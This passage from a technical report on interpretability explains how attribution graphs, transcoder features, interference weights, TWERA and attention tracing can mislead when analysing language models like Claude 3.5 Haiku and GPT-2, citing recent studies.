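A neuron is the same unit on every prompt, and so is a feature within one dictionary, while a supernode's members can change. But even a fixed unit can have different roles. One of the Llama neurons from the addition study has a label about Lyndon B. Johnson, but it also tracks sums with a 6 in the tens place. If it were active on both a history question and an addition problem, that wouldn't show a shared mechanism. Polysemantic neurons can therefore make two prompts look more alike than they are.

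Learned features can make the mechanisms behind two prompts look less alike than they are. In the test described earlier, Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", perhaps because each feature responds to a different kind of context in which the word fits. Someone who looked for one prompt's features on another prompt could easily conclude that the model had switched mechanisms, even if the dictionary had only split one concept into several features.

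Grouping the features into a "say during" supernode hides this problem, because the supernodes on two prompts may have the same label but few features in common. Suppose one supernode has five features, the other has six, and they share two. If the shared features supply 80% of each supernode's effect on the logit for "during", the supernodes are nearly the same unit, but if they supply only 5%, the supernodes share little except the label. This comparison should exclude features that are active on almost every prompt, since they would be shared anyway.

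Two groups of features with little overlap may still have the same function. To test this, a researcher can suppress the second prompt's group, activate the first prompt's group in its place, and see whether the later features and the answer recover. This test is much more informative for an intermediate group than for an output group, because any features that promote "during" will restore that word, whatever normally activates them. To pass, a "Texas" group must restore "Austin" when the question is about the capital and "Houston" when it is about the largest city.

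Fixing a group's members before looking at new prompts is better still. ADAG builds one set of groups for a collection of prompts, so researchers could test those groups on prompts left out of the clustering. If a group has a large effect on the original prompts but a small one on the new prompts, its label describes the model's behavior on the original prompts better than its behavior in general.

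Even prompts that seem to pose the same task can involve different mechanisms. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia 160M's were sensitive to smaller changes in wording. When they translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the information passing between them was often specific to the language. Finding that a model uses the same attention head in all four languages therefore doesn't establish that the head reads the same information in each.

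### Connections that don't depend on the prompt

Another way to make a general claim is to read the virtual weights between features. In the earlier example, the weight from the "Texas" feature to the "say Austin" feature at the same token was 1.2, and it would be the same on every prompt. If such weights were easy to read, a researcher could list everything that "Texas" activates without running any text. The list would omit connections that pass through attention from other tokens, because those depend on where the heads attend.

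The main obstacle is interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that when features share dimensions, the weights between them have to share dimensions too. The two-concept network from the start of the report shows how. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx) with W = (1, −1), so its effective weights are:

| | To output 1 | To output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From concept 1 | 1 | −1 |
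| From concept 2 | −1 | 1 |

The task only requires each concept to activate its own output. The weights of −1 exist because both concepts use the same dimension. These weights make the network lose both concepts when both are present. They are also as large in magnitude as the useful weights, so discarding small weights wouldn't remove them. Olah and his co-authors found a similar overlap in size in a larger toy model, although they describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

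Real models show signs of the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from their 18-layer model and checked which of the connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. Some of those pairs may be active together on rare text that the sample missed.

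### Weighting by co-activation

A natural remedy is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues use a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, where V is the virtual weight:

TWERA = V × (average of source activation × target activation) / (average target activation)

Here is an invented example. A "say a game name" feature has an activation of 2 on 20 tokens in a corpus and is inactive elsewhere. Four other features connect to it:

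| Source feature | Virtual weight | Source activation on those 20 tokens | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.5 | 4 on eight of them, 0 on the rest | 0.8 |
| Arabic script | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sports pages | 0.05 | 20 on all of them | 1.0 |
| Cooking | −3 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA removes the large weight from "Arabic script", which never has any effect in this corpus. For a real "say a game name" feature, it removed many unrelated connections from the top of the list and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

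The other two rows show how TWERA can mislead. "Sports pages" ranks first with a tenth of the chess feature's weight, because it is strongly active whenever the target is. Ameisen and colleagues likewise found many extremely small weights with high TWERA values. "Cooking" may be important because it keeps the game feature off in recipes, but TWERA scores it the same as a connection that does nothing. The ranking also depends on the corpus, so a claim based on it covers the kinds of text in that corpus and isn't really independent of the prompt.

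Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, directly measured the harm these weights do in a one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse. Ranking the connections by their estimated effect on the output probabilities, instead of by size, moved "utions" far down and brought up plausible continuations in capital letters.

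The researchers then tried to remove interference from the whole model. Its 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, but left roughly 100 million. Almost half of the weights in a random sample helped the model at least slightly on average. They conclude that better filtering is unlikely to make the model readable and that it needs a better set of units. They also found that TWERA gave results quite similar to those from their own measure, so its flaws are probably not the main obstacle.

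Restricting claims to a narrow domain works better for now. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, feed features for saying a number that ends in 5. The researchers knew every prompt in this domain, so these connections support a general claim about two-digit addition, which no single graph could.

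### Features that matter because they are off

A claim that something is absent can be wrong because the graph left out a node for practical reasons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, traced inputs for only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes to save memory. This is easy to check by running the prompt and looking up the missing feature's activation. Four other causes of a missing node are harder to rule out.

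An inactive feature can matter because something has suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for familiar people and answerable questions turn off "can't answer" features in Haiku. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but an attribution graph omits them because it contains only active features.

The edge formula shows why tracing backwards from the answer can't recover inactive features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature adds 0.8 to the refusal logit per unit of activation. On the Jordan prompt its activation is 0, so its edge is 0 × 0.8 = 0. On a prompt about the invented "Michael Batkin" its activation is 5, so its edge is 5 × 0.8 = 4. To explain why the model answered one prompt and not the other, a reader needs this difference of 4, which neither graph shows alone.

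Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing pairs of contrasting prompts and examining features active on at least one prompt in the pair. This works well when there is an obvious contrasting prompt. When there isn't, they suggest looking for inactive features that would turn on if a single active feature were removed, but they did not test this.

Neurons have the same problem. A neuron in a gated MLP is rarely at exactly zero, but when its activation is close to zero, its calculated contribution usually is too. Comparing two prompts also works for neurons, because the comparison scores the change in activation. SAE or transcoder features are probably the better choice here, since a researcher is more likely to recognise a single "can't answer" feature than a change spread over many neurons.

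### Steps hidden by frozen attention

An attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it sometimes leaves out the step that decides the answer. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that features on the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the deciding step here.

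The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, where the correct option is B. Features on the "B" token promote the answer "B", but the graph doesn't show how the model selected that option over the others. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model never evaluated which date was right.

Switching to neurons wouldn't help, at least with the tracing method Arora and colleagues used, because it freezes attention too. SAE features on the residual stream can do better. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head gives to one token when it is at another:

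score = x_q · M x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the token doing the attending, x_k is the stream at the token it might attend to, and M is a matrix that belongs to the head. If each stream vector is a sum of SAE features plus an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, with some extra terms for errors and biases. A pair with activations a and b and decoder directions d and d′ contributes

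a × b × (d · M d′)

Suppose features for the name of an aunt or uncle are active at 2 on the second "Aunt" and at 3 on "Sally", and the last factor is 0.5. That pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. 100 active features on each side give 10,000 pairs to rank. The same calculation with the neurons of ten Llama layers would have about 20 billion pairs, most of them hard to label.

Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge in the graph. This is difficult with transcoders, because an edge that spans several layers can pass through any chain of heads. With 20 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer's heads, there are about 4 million routes through five layers, even ignoring token positions. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, contributions through MLPs are then no longer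 linear, and that linearity was the reason for using transcoders.

In the "Sally" example, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only in those heads' calculation of where to attend. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to "correct answer" features on option B, and interventions that moved those features to other options supported this explanation. But the researchers couldn't trace how Haiku had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

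Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Using the same method, Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another responded when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' attention flipped the answer to "No". The researchers had guessed that Haiku would first recall the colour of a banana and then compare. They say they saw no clear evidence of this separate recall step, which is a sensible way to report an absence, since the step could still be hidden in the errors.

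A high score doesn't fully explain why a token gets attention, because its share also depends on the other tokens' scores. If "Sally" scores 4 and the only other token scores 0.5, "Sally" gets about 97% of the attention. Adding another name that also scores 4 cuts that share to about 49%, even though every pair of features contributes the same amount to the score for "Sally" as before. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores at every position, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter for how attention is divided.

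Franco and colleagues deal with the competition directly by removing pieces of information from a head's inputs, recalculating its attention each time, until its attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the explanation. Their method needs no trained dictionary, so it has no reconstruction errors, but its nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs. By their test, 63% of the pieces were interpretable in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B, so the method may be less useful on larger models.

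He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace attention itself in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, training a sparse substitute for an attention layer that is meant to separate jobs mixed together across ordinary heads. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine these units with transcoder features and list the feature pairs that contribute to each unit's attention. This makes the missing attention step available in a public tool, although a second learned replacement can add errors. Kamath and colleagues had tried two other ways of learning units for attention layers, and found that errors built up until error nodes dominated the graph.

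Researchers can also simplify a model before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a version of GPT-2 to attend to fewer tokens. Explaining 90% of an edge then took, on average, 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, this explains the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

These methods supply much of the missing information about the attention step, but they don't find suppressed features automatically and can't interpret what is inside an error node. Many new graphs don't use them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, still treats attention as constant. Unless a paper says otherwise, it's safest to assume that its graph can't show why the model attended where it did.

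### Graphs made mostly of errors

When Haiku refused the disguised request for malware, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node. The graph therefore couldn't show whether Haiku had decoded the words, recognised a few fragments or reacted only to the odd spelling. The lack of a "malware" feature on those words isn't evidence for any of these explanations. The CLT was probably trained on little text like this, so it would have reconstructed the activations badly whatever Haiku was doing.

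The absence of a concept from an attribution graph is stronger evidence when the graph explains more of the input. Suppose a refusal feature receives 10 units of input, 9 from other features and 1 from errors. If none of those features concerns malware, the errors could still contain a malware signal, but it would be a small part of the total unless other errors cancelled it. If features supply only 1 unit and errors supply 9, the graph shows almost nothing about what caused the refusal. A good score for the whole graph doesn't rule this out, because the errors may be concentrated on the few tokens that matter.

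Neurons have an advantage here because they have no reconstruction errors, so a researcher can trace the refusal back through them. Their labels, which come from more ordinary text, may be of little use, but interventions don't require labels. A researcher could set the most influential neurons on the disguised words to their values from a harmless request with the same odd spelling, and see whether Haiku still refuses. SAE features would have much the same problem as the CLT, unless someone trained the SAE on disguised text.

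### Concepts the dictionary never learned

A graph can have small errors overall and still lack a feature for the concept in question. Ameisen and colleagues say their dictionaries are too small to include every concept the model might know. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Their largest CLT for Haiku was trained on about 16 billion tokens, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have come up about 16 times, which is probably too few for it to get its own feature.

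Shabalin and Piotrowski give a small example of how a representation can seem absent because of the dictionary used. They drew graphs for a prompt that the model completes with "red". With the public Gemma Scope transcoders, each relevant feature in the pruned graph closely followed one of three neurons. With a transcoder they had trained themselves, the graph included several features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". These features combined a few neurons, each of which also responded to other things. Someone with only the first graph might have concluded that the model has no specific representation of "red" here. The researchers call their evidence weak, and it comes from one prompt, but it shows that the first graph alone was not enough to tell whether the model has such a representation.

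Neurons can't leave out a concept in this way, because together they contain everything the MLPs compute. But someone reading them one at a time may not recognise the concept, as the Arabic and Hebrew examples showed. A new SAE trained on text about the concept is more likely to give it a readable feature. If that SAE has no such feature either, there is stronger evidence that the concept is absent, though an SAE with a different seed or width might still have had one.

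When the concept is known in advance, a linear probe is usually a better test than any dictionary. If a probe trained on labelled examples can detect the concept in new text, the information is present even if the graph has no node for it. Removing the probe's direction from the activations can show whether the model's answer depends on that direction. If the probe fails at every layer, that is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept in a simple linear form on that kind of text, though it could still represent the concept in another form or on other kinds of text.
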